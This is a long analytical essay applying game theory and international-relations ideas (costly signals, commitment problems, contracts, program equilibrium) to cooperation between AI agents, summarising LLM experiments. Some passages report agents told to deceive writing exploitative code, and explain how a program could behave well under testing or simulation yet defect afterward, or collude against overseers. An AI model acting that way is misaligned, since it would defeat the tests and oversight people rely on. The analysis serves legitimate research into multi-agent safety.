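**Staged access** follows Kydd's model most closely. Alder's and Birch's agents could exchange their records in two batches, with the more valuable batch second if trust is low. The first batch should make up 17 to 20 percent of the total value if trust is 10 percent, and 40 to 67 percent if trust is one third. A small trial is safe, but a hostile agent has good reason to behave well during the trial if it expects to receive something much more valuable afterward.

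The same problem arises when an agent's power is growing. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that rising states are hard to trust because even hostile ones have reason to cooperate while they are weak. China's cooperative behavior in the early 2000s could not settle American doubts, because a hostile China would also have wanted to avoid opposition until it was stronger. If Birch plans to give its agent more permissions next year, the agent's good behavior under today's limits is weak evidence of how it will behave later.

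Suppose instead that each agent places a **deposit** of 2 with a third party and loses it if it defects. A hostile agent then does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so its partner no longer needs to know whether it is hostile. Political scientists call this tying one's hands, as opposed to sinking costs, in which the sender gives something up whether or not it keeps its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two categories, installment costs and reducible costs.

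Yoder argues that signals that don't hurt honest senders are common when states make threats but rare when they offer reassurance. A leader who makes a public threat suffers politically only for backing down. But most ways of reassuring a rival, such as disarming, make even an honest state less secure. Deposits could let AI agents reassure each other with smaller losses, provided that the third party judges their actions correctly. If it mistakes cooperation for defection 5 percent of the time, an honest agent loses 0.1 on average from a deposit of 2.

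**Forgone gains** can also be signals, as when Birch's agent leaves the customer list alone. They are most useful when the agent does not know that its partner is watching for a signal, because a hostile agent that knows may give up the gain to win trust it can exploit later. Alder could also look at how Birch's agent treats Birch's own customers. This behavior resembles a state's domestic policy in that the other side cannot easily exploit it, but it is informative only if agents that mislead customers also tend to exploit partners.

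In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), one agent made a concession and the other returned it. The two agents played firms that chose how much to sell, knowing that a larger total supply would lower the price. Each began by selling 5 units. In round 2, one agent cut its sales to 4, which by the game's formula reduced its own profit from 25 to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The other agent later cut its sales as well, and by round 5 each sold 3.75 units and earned about 28.

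The first agent took a small loss, and both ended up better off, much as in step-by-step reassurance. But neither agent had a hidden type in this game, and a selfish agent that expected the other to follow could have made the same concession. The experiment therefore shows that LLM agents can return a concession, but not that they can tell a benign partner from a hostile one.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) comes closer to testing that ability. LLM agents negotiated repeatedly in groups that included one secret adversary. After each game, they assessed the others using one of three methods: a statistical reputation score, a fixed list of behaviors, or criteria of their own. Agents with accurate assessments but no guidance on how to use them did not do significantly better than agents that kept no such record.

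Walsh found something similar in American policy toward Gorbachev, where better beliefs did not always lead to more cooperation. For LLM agents, guidance on how to act on trust may matter as much as the signals. It is also hard to tell what an agent has concluded from a signal. Liu and colleagues compare agents' choices in a stag hunt with a rule that estimates future cooperation from the cooperation visible so far, but they note that a match would not prove the agents form such an estimate.

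CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that costly signals about AI can also bring transparency into conflict with privacy and security. Alder could give strong evidence that its agent is safe by publishing the agent's complete logs, but those logs would reveal the weak points in its network. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) proposes a less demanding approach in which agents give structured reasons for their actions and their partners make limited checks of those reasons.

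## Commitment: repetition, contracts and enforcement

A costly signal helps when one agent does not know what the other wants, but not when both know that one of them will later want to break its promise. Suppose Birch's agent offers to pay next month for records that Alder's agent sends today, and the two firms will never deal again. Both firms would gain from the sale. But once Birch has the records, it will have no reason to pay, and Alder's agent can foresee this no matter how well it understands Birch's aims.

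*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) distinguishes this commitment problem from the security dilemma. In the security dilemma, states mistrust each other because they cannot observe each other's motives, or because those motives may change. In a commitment problem, states understand each other perfectly and their motives stay the same, but one of them will have a reason to break the deal. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer leaving each other alone to a gunfight. Without a sheriff to keep the peace, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

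The gunslingers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, talking can fail to produce cooperation even when players know each other's payoffs. In one of the Manchester stag hunts, fewer than a fifth of pairs cooperated after exchanging messages. Fearon is therefore too optimistic when he thinks a stag hunt between two states should cause little trouble because they could solve it by talking if coordination were the only problem.

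### A deal that both sides want but cannot keep

Shifting power can create a commitment problem. The following example uses the odds from Slantchev's lecture notes *Rationalist Theories of War*. Two countries divide the income from a territory this year and next, and the income is worth 1 each year. If they fight, the winner keeps all the income from then on, and the war costs each country 0.05. One country is declining, with a 75 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 33 percent chance next year.

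| Total over both years | Declining country | Rising country |
|---|---|---|
| **War this year** | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| **A 75–25 split in both years** | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| **Most generous deal the rising country would keep** | 1.38 | 0.62 |

Both countries prefer the 75–25 split to war, but the split cannot last. Next year the rising country could expect 0.62 from fighting, so it would not settle for 0.25. The declining country can therefore count on at most 0.38 next year. Even with all of this year's income, its total would be 1.38, less than it can expect from war, so it attacks now.

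The rising country may be sincere when it promises to keep the split, but both countries know that keeping the promise will be against its interests next year. Fearon and Slantchev both stress that the declining country fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not a later attack.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for such failures. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single step by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, what the rising country can secure by fighting increases by 0.17, while avoiding war saves only 0.10. If the declining country's chance of winning fell to 40 percent instead of 33 percent, the shift would be small enough for a lasting deal.

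Uncertainty can even help here. If the declining country thinks its chance of winning next year is equally likely to be 33 or 50 percent, it can expect up to 1.47 from peace, so it has a reason to wait.

Powell shows that the same condition covers two other cases. In the first, striking first brings an advantage, so a country that holds back hands this advantage to its rival, which is itself a shift in power. In the second, countries bargain over something that makes its owner stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defense of Leningrad, and the two countries went to war. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

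The historical evidence that shifting power alone can cause war is limited. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon points out that Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. He concludes that fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

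Alder would be in the declining country's position if Birch were about to install a much more capable agent. Birch could promise to keep sharing on today's terms, but Alder might do better to end the partnership while its own records still gave it some leverage.

One way to commit is to limit one's own future choices. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, explains that the limit must be visible to others and irreversible. Hernán Cortés beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. A government can also hand a decision to someone who is less tempted to back out, or set up a system that acts automatically. Such systems are risky because a false alarm will also trigger them. In the sale of records, Birch could put the money in an account that pays Alder as soon as the records arrive. Alder's agent would no longer need to rely on Birch's promise, though it would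 need to trust whoever runs the account.

### How repetition enforces cooperation

Agents that will meet again can enforce a deal themselves by refusing to cooperate with a partner that breaks it. *Discounted Repeated Games* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) calculates how much the players must value future payoffs for this to work. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever.

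Let δ be the weight of each round relative to the one before. A player that always cooperates gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/2.

The next round must therefore count at least half as much as the current one. If the payoff for defecting alone were 10 instead of 5, the next round would have to count at least about 78 percent as much.

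The weight can also represent the chance that there will be another round. If the game has a 10 or 25 percent chance of ending after each round, permanent retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation. If the chance of ending is 75 percent, the weight is only 0.25, and an agent does better by defecting.

In theory, **a known last round** stops repetition from sustaining cooperation, as in the 60-second games described earlier. Both players expect defection in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in any round before it.

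**Changing partners** has a similar effect. If Alder's agent meets a different agent every day, and none of them knows how it treated the others, it can cheat without facing retaliation.

**Poor monitoring** makes permanent retaliation wasteful. Suppose each agent's cooperation has a 5 percent chance of looking like defection, and both agents see the same error. The weight they must place on future payoffs rises only from 50 to 55 percent, but an error ends cooperation permanently after about ten rounds on average. More forgiving strategies avoid this, as the discussion of tit-for-tat showed. Slow detection raises the required weight further.

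Repetition also cannot help the gunslingers, Fearon argues, because a single betrayal can eliminate the victim.

### LLM agents and the chance of another round

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether LLM agents respond to the chance that a game will end. They ran seven tournaments of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In six of them, two LLM agents played against ten programmed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and each agent and strategy started with two copies. In the last, LLM agents from three companies played one another and two programmed strategies. After each of the first four phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them.

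The prompts included the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round. They also included instructions for the agents to maximize their total score and to write down their reasoning before each move. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Tournament | Chance of ending | Google's agent | OpenAI's agent | Anthropic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older models** | 10% | 63% | 81% | – |
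| **Older models** | 25% | 47% | 80% | – |
| **Newer models** | 10% | 85% | 88% | – |
| **Newer models** | 25% | 77% | 87% | – |
| **Newer models** | 75% | 2% | 96% | – |
| **Newer models, random player added in each phase** | 10% | 84% | 87% | – |
| **Three companies** | 10% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

The behavior of Google's newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, largely matched the formula. It cooperated most of the time when future rounds mattered enough and almost never otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more when the match was likely to end immediately. Other players exploited it, and it had disappeared by the third phase, while the number of Gemini copies grew from 2 to 16 out of 24.

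The agents also differed in how often they cooperated with a partner that had just exploited them. In the tournament between models from three companies, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in the next round 63 percent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47 percent and Gemini 9 percent.

The agents wrote nearly 32,000 explanations. Two of the models that had played in the tournaments, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, classified a random tenth of them. More than 90 percent of Gemini's explanations referred to how long the game might last, compared with 76 percent of OpenAI's. About three quarters of each agent's explanations discussed the opponent's likely behavior, although the two classifiers often disagreed about what counted as this.

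Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the agents' reasoning produced their choices. After a defection, OpenAI's agent retaliated 76 percent of the time when it discussed its opponent and never when it did not. In one case, Gemini cooperated despite a 75 percent chance that the game would end after each round, because it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33.

The miscalculation is suggestive, but it is only one case. The correlations could also arise if a model settled on a move and then wrote reasons to fit it. Changing the reasoning and checking whether the move changed would be a better test. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, using small models that are now well out of date. Their results show that LLM agents can respond very differently to the same incentives, but they are weak evidence of how current models would play.

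### Reputation, mediators and contracts

When partners change, a record of past behavior can replace direct retaliation. Buyers in an online marketplace check the ratings of sellers they have never dealt with. **Reputation** works this way among agents too, but the record can be hard to interpret. If Birch's agent defected last week, it may have cheated an honest partner or punished a dishonest one. To tell which, Alder's agent needs to know how that partner had behaved earlier, and perhaps how the partner's own previous partners had behaved.

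**Mediation** works even in a single round. Each agent may let a third party, the mediator, choose for it. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that delegate get 3 each. If one of them defects on its own, the mediator defects for the other and both get 1. An agent never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

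A **contract** changes the payoffs by requiring one agent to pay the other. Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents agree that whoever defects alone will pay the other 2.5.

| Prisoner's dilemma with a contract | Birch's agent cooperates | Birch's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Alder's agent defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, as with the deposits discussed earlier, but here the payment also compensates the victim.

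### Comparing the mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared these mechanisms using the same games and LLM agents. It first proved that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can all support cooperation in equilibrium, provided repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputations include information about past partners. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the proof does not show what agents will do.

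The researchers used four games in which agents do better by defecting, at least once they reason about what the others will do:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, defecting alone 3 and cooperating alone 0.
- **Public goods game:** Three players decide whether to contribute to a fund, which grows by half before they divide it equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. Both would do well at $5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives the price down to $2.
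- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The researchers told each agent to maximize its own points and had the models play in every possible combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

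In the repeated games, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. In the reputation games, agents changed partners every round. They saw their current partner's recent record and, in one version, the records of that partner's earlier partners as well. With mediation, each agent proposed a mediator, the group voted on which to use, and each agent then decided whether to delegate to it. Contracts worked the same way, with each agent deciding whether to accept the contract the group had chosen.

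The table shows the average score across the four games, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models became more common. They could not do this for reputation.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
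| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 0.32 | – |
| **Reputation, earlier partners' records too** | 0.23 | – |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that stronger reasoners cooperate less without a mechanism. But in their own tests, all the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they had reasoning enabled. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, about half the time in three of the games. The researchers speculate that developers now train all models on written reasoning, including those that do not reason before answering. The prompts told agents to maximize their own points in a single round, which made defecting the correct answer, so the results do not show that the models would betray a partner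 under other instructions.

Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population, and contracts clearly beat repetition. But the reported ranges for contracts and mediation overlap slightly, and those for mediation and repetition overlap more. After selection, all three mechanisms produced nearly full cooperation. Mediation did worse than contracts at first largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available.

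Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In a separate stag hunt, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the cooperation problem for GPT-4o and Qwen. Contracts may be too complicated for weak models in a game where each model only needs to expect its partner to cooperate.

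Repetition helped less when partners changed. The average score fell from 0.59 with the same partner to 0.32 or 0.23 with changing partners, even though agents could see how each partner had behaved. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history yet, so they had little reason to build a good record. Additional information about earlier partners made the results slightly worse, although in theory it should help agents tell punishment from cheating.

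Reputation might work better in a different form. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde notes that the experiment tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. For example, the agents had no shared rule about what counted as good behavior, and might have read the records better with one. Tewolde also suggests that contracts did well because they state the new incentives openly, while an agent has to work out what a history implies.

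### Who makes the agents pay?

In CoopEval, the researchers' software carried out every contract and every mediator's plan, so no agent could refuse to pay. Alder and Birch would have to find someone to do this for them, and neither would accept the other in that role.

States face the same difficulty because there is no world government to enforce treaties. As Slantchev explains, a state can rely on another's promise only if the other will still want to keep it when the time comes. The threat of losing future cooperation can be enough to make states keep their promises. In trade, for example, many countries automatically impose tariffs on goods that another country subsidizes. The threat is much less useful when one side could settle a dispute permanently by force.

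States can also change what they will want to do later. During the Cold War, American troops in Western Europe were too few to defeat the Soviet army. But a Soviet invasion would have killed many of them, and the United States could then hardly have stayed out of the war. The troops made the American promise to defend Europe more credible than a treaty alone would have.

Alder and Birch have an advantage over states because a court can order a firm to pay damages. This works best if the same court has authority over both firms and there is clear evidence of what their agents did. The harm must also be something money can repair. If Birch's agent publishes the weak points in Alder's network, a judgment two years later will not make them secret again.

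A platform that hosts both agents could act faster by holding a deposit from each firm and paying the victim automatically when an agent defects. It would have to recognize the defection, which is difficult if the agent sends records that look complete but leave out the most important entries. The payment must also be large enough to deter defection. With the payoffs above, 2.5 is enough for an agent that gets 5 by defecting alone, but if it could get 10, the payment would have to be more than 7.

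An enforcer could even solve the problem of shifting power. In the example of the two countries, the rising country would gain at most 0.47 by breaking its promise next year. If it deposited 0.5 with a bank that neither country could seize, and would lose the deposit by breaking the promise, it would stick to the 75–25 split and the declining country would have no reason to attack.

The same tools can enforce agreements that harm others. Tewolde warns that agents might use them to collude. If Alder and Birch agreed to keep their prices high, a court would normally refuse to enforce the agreement, but a platform that made payments automatically would enforce it unless someone had designed it to check for collusion.

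A contract between agents also has to bind their owners. Birch could let its agent sign, then replace the agent or change its instructions the day before a payment was due. Alder should accept the agent's signature only if Birch remains liable whatever happens to the agent, or if Birch no longer controls the money.

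## Agents that can inspect or recognise each other

Contracts and deposits depend on an outsider who can make the agents pay. Software agents may be able to cooperate without one, because they can show each other the code that will decide what they do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz set out this theory, called program equilibrium, in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The programs read each other and then cooperate or defect, and the players get the payoffs for those actions. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

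The simplest example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents both submit it in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from the opening section. The programs match, so both cooperate and each agent gets 1. If Alder's agent submits anything else, the programs differ and Birch's defects. Alder's agent then gets 0 if its new program defects and −0.5 if it cooperates. Neither agent gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a game whose only equilibrium is normally mutual defection. This works because an agent can no longer defect while its partner still cooperates.

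This equilibrium is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by a comment, which doesn't affect what the copy does. Two firms that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce the same text. Each firm could add a list of other programs to accept, but the list would cover only the programs the firm had thought of.

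### Programs that look for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes a program that cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the rules of proof are sound, nobody can exploit this program, because it cooperates only with partners that cooperate with it.

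It is less obvious what happens when two such programs meet. Each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, which looks like a circle with no way in. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb provides one:

1. Let X be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of X existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so X would be true.
3. The programs' proof system can establish step 2 from the code alone.
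4. Löb's theorem says that if a proof system can show "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.
5. A proof of X therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The two programs do not need the same text, or even the same programming language.

Barasz and colleagues set no limit on how long the programs can search for a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that the result still holds when the proof length is limited, provided the limit is high enough. They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and around 95 percent wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

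The opposite rule, to cooperate unless one can prove that the partner will defect, leads to worse results, although it sounds friendlier. The same argument applies with "both programs defect" as X, so two programs that follow this rule find a proof that they will both defect, and they defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when the two rules meet. The program that demands proof of cooperation defects and exploits the more trusting one, which cooperates. Critch and colleagues think the lesson may extend to human institutions, in which case an organization that is about to open its files to a partner should first adopt the rule "we cooperate once we know they will".

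Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, in which both agents submit programs that always defect. But it is easier to escape than in an ordinary stag hunt, because an agent that switches to the proof-seeking program loses nothing if its partner keeps defecting. In an ordinary stag hunt, an agent that cooperates alone loses l.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program could also predict its partner by running the partner's code. If both programs did this, they would keep running each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates without running its partner's code with a small probability, such as 10 percent, and otherwise runs the code and copies what the partner does.

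1. Alder's program draws a random number. One time in ten, it cooperates immediately.
2. Otherwise it runs a copy of Birch's program, which also cooperates immediately one time in ten.
3. Otherwise that copy runs a copy of Alder's program, and so on.
4. Eventually one of the copies cooperates outright. The program that ran it does the same, and so does each program before it, back to the first.

The chain contains ten programs on average, and 99 percent of chains end within 44 programs. If the probability is 1 percent, the figure Conitzer and Oesterheld use, the average chain contains 100.

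Against a partner that always defects, Alder's program cooperates one time in ten. The defector gets 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 on average, much less than the 1 it would get by cooperating, so submitting this program is an equilibrium. Alder's agent loses 0.05 on average against the defector, which the proof-seeking program avoids. With these payoffs, the equilibrium holds as long as the probability of cooperating outright is at most two thirds.

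Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulation partly because it works on programs that are hard to analyze, such as large neural networks. But with three players, the simulations may never end. For example, if each program runs both of the others nine times in ten, every copy starts 1.8 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how deep the simulations go. Players can then reach any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some of those outcomes.

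### What happens when programs really meet

Early attempts to use programs that could read each other's code were discouraging. In a 2013 tournament for such programs, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random (Glass, 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*).

LLM agents are better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

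Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code. Before the next match, each agent studied the other's last program and wrote a new one. The researchers told some agents to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximize their payoff. The deceptive agents often wrote code meant to exploit or mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population playing the prisoner's dilemma, either the agents told to avoid deception or the deceptive ones could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the payoff maximizers always took over.

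The experiment is weaker evidence about the effects of reading code than it first appears, because the programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and later relied mainly on how earlier matches had gone. Since the games were repeated, the threat of ordinary retaliation could also have led the agents to cooperate.

Glass tested single encounters, using strategies written in plain English. One player either shares a sum equally with the other (cooperates) or keeps it all (defects), and then they swap roles. An LLM reads both strategies and applies the deciding player's. Of the nine strategies, the winner cooperated only with players whose strategies would cooperate with it. Always defecting came last and always cooperating came second to last. Two other LLMs made the same decision as the first LLM in more than 96 percent of cases.

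When two copies of the winning strategy meet, the strategy's text is consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The LLM judge chose cooperation, which Glass describes as "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". A different judge could choose defection. The LLM judge also applied every strategy as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

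### Similarity instead of inspection

An agent that cannot read its partner's program may still know that they tend to make the same decisions. This will be common, because many agents run on the same few models. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability b and otherwise defects. With CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2b and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating looks better once b is above 50 percent. If the partner otherwise makes the opposite choice instead of always defecting, b must be above 75 percent.

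Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's own choice is evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Under causal decision theory, the agent should defect, because its choice does not influence the partner and defecting yields a payoff 1 higher whatever the partner does. Program equilibrium avoids the dispute, since a change in one program causes the other to act differently. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies a case in between, where the players submit programs but each program receives only a number measuring how much the two differ.

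In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine LLMs how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and asked each model ten times at every level what it would do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all but GPT-4o almost always defected, as in CoopEval.

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
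|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Always defected at 0%, and switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less at higher scores, falling to zero |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | Always defected |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

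In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff, not the good of both players. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players.

The source of the score had little effect on how the models responded. Kundu and colleagues told them in some trials that it measured agreement on moral questions or a science exam, and in others that it came from coin tosses or rolls of a die. Gemini and Claude responded even to the random scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated them as noise, but at a random score of 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

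The researchers also calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers on four tests. When the scores came from moral questions or personality tests, the agents achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than mediation achieved in CoopEval and less than contracts did. When the scores came from a very hard exam, on which the models' answers differed widely, the agents almost always defected. But when the models rated one another's similarity after reading the answers and explanations, they gave high ratings even on that exam and cooperated much more.

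Similarity is therefore a promising way to produce cooperation, but it doesn't reliably show whether cooperation is safe. Alder's and Birch's agents could run on the same model and agree on 99 percent of test questions even though only one has orders to put customers ahead of security. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could also manipulate agents with made-up similarity scores.

### Is the code on display the code that runs?

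Program equilibrium assumes that the program an agent shows is the one that makes its decision. Barasz and colleagues identify this perfectly reliable exchange of code as the most artificial part of their setup.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to its partner, single programs can sustain only the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. If Birch's program would cooperate with the program Alder's agent displays, Alder's agent can secretly run a different one, defect, and get 1.5 instead of 1.

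The same theorem limits what testing can achieve. If Birch's agent tests Alder's program on sample cases, the program can cooperate on those and defect on any others. Testing works only if the program cannot tell a test from the real decision. Simulation has the same weakness, since a program that detects when its partner is simulating it can cooperate in the simulation and defect afterward.

Agents can cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, with payoffs twice those in the prisoner's dilemma table. Each program got an imperfect clue about which program it was facing, and cooperated if it was confident enough that its partner was one it would normally cooperate with. When the programs required 80 percent confidence, every population ended in mutual defection if the clue removed 47 percent of the uncertainty,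 and in full cooperation if it removed 48 percent. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. The exact figures depend on the eight programs, but the results suggest that a small loss of transparency can end cooperation suddenly. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a reason to control what agents can learn about each other when their cooperation would be collusion against the people overseeing them.

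Alder and Birch could prevent secret substitutions by giving their programs to a platform that runs both. They would have to trust the platform, much as they would have to trust whoever enforced a contract. For an LLM agent, the platform would have to prevent changes to the agent's instructions, memory and surrounding software as well as to the model, because a change in any of these could turn a benign agent into a hostile one.

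Even the right code is of little use if the partner cannot understand it. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on how such networks work internally will help, but acknowledge a wide gap between their small programs and LLMs.

Each LLM agent can get around the problem by writing a short program that makes this one decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, so that its partner has to understand only that program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly proposes using LLMs as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies, in place of formal proof. How accurate they must be depends on how much an agent loses if it cooperates and its partner does not. The short program also cannot guarantee that the file it sends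 is complete, because the underlying network prepares the file.

### Exploitation and the race to commit

An agent that cooperates unconditionally is in danger if others can read its code. Barasz and colleagues designed a stricter version of their program that also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. This version cooperates with copies of itself and with the original, but defects against any partner that cooperates with everyone. Agents that open their code should therefore make their cooperation conditional. If only one agent opens its code, a partner that can run the program repeatedly may also discover the worst deal that agent would accept.

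Conditional programs can also enforce unfair deals. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any outcome the players can reach, including very unequal ones, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. Suppose the agents can send part of their records, with gains and losses in the prisoner's dilemma proportional to the share sent. Alder's agent publishes a program that sends half its records if Birch's agent sends everything, and otherwise sends nothing. Birch's agent accepts, because it gets 0.25 by doing so and at best 0 by refusing. Alder's agent gets 1.25.

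Birch's agent would have done better by publishing the same demand first. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has learned much about the other, which creates a commitment race. If both publish the demand at about the same time, each program waits for the other to send everything, and both agents get 0. Even though each can read the other's program perfectly, both do worse than if they had published a simple offer to exchange everything.

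An agent could submit a program that rejects unequal deals, but this deters a demand only if the other agent sees the program before committing itself, so going first is still an advantage. A platform could remove that advantage by collecting both programs before revealing either, unless the agents could bind themselves in some other way beforehand. Both agents could still submit incompatible demands. Barasz and colleagues leave open how programs like theirs should settle such conflicts when several cooperative outcomes are possible.

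### Inspection that reveals secrets

Arms inspectors have long faced the problem that checking a rival's promises can expose its secrets. To confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, inspectors could measure the radiation it gives off, but detailed measurements would also reveal how the warhead works. One solution is a detector that hides its readings and shows only a green or red light. But both countries have to trust the detector. The warhead's owner may worry that the detector stores the readings, and the inspectors may worry that the owner has rigged the light.

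If Birch inspected the instructions and memory of Alder's agent, it would learn the weak points in Alder's network, just as it would from the agent's published logs. Suppose mistrust is 40 percent in a stag hunt with g = 0.5 and l = 1, so the agents will not cooperate without inspection. If inspection always reveals the partner's type, a benign agent gains 1 in the 60 percent of cases where its partner is also benign. In the other 40 percent, a hostile partner may use what it has seen to do damage. Mutual inspection is worthwhile only if that damage is less than 1.5. At 80 percent mistrust, the limit falls to 0.25, so inspection becomes less attractive as mistrust rises, even though the agents have more to learn from it.

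A platform could act like the detector by examining both agents and telling each firm only whether the other's agent would cooperate. This would protect the weak points from Birch, but not from the platform or anyone who broke into it.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a narrower form of inspection, modeled on disarmament. The players take turns giving up options, and each verifies the other's last step before taking its own. The steps must be arranged so that nobody gains by stopping partway, which is not possible in every game. But if players can also give up particular ways of choosing at random, they can always reach cooperation. Software could give up its options one line of code at a time. A partner would then only have to check those lines and make sure that nothing else in the program could override them.

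## How far models of states apply to AI agents

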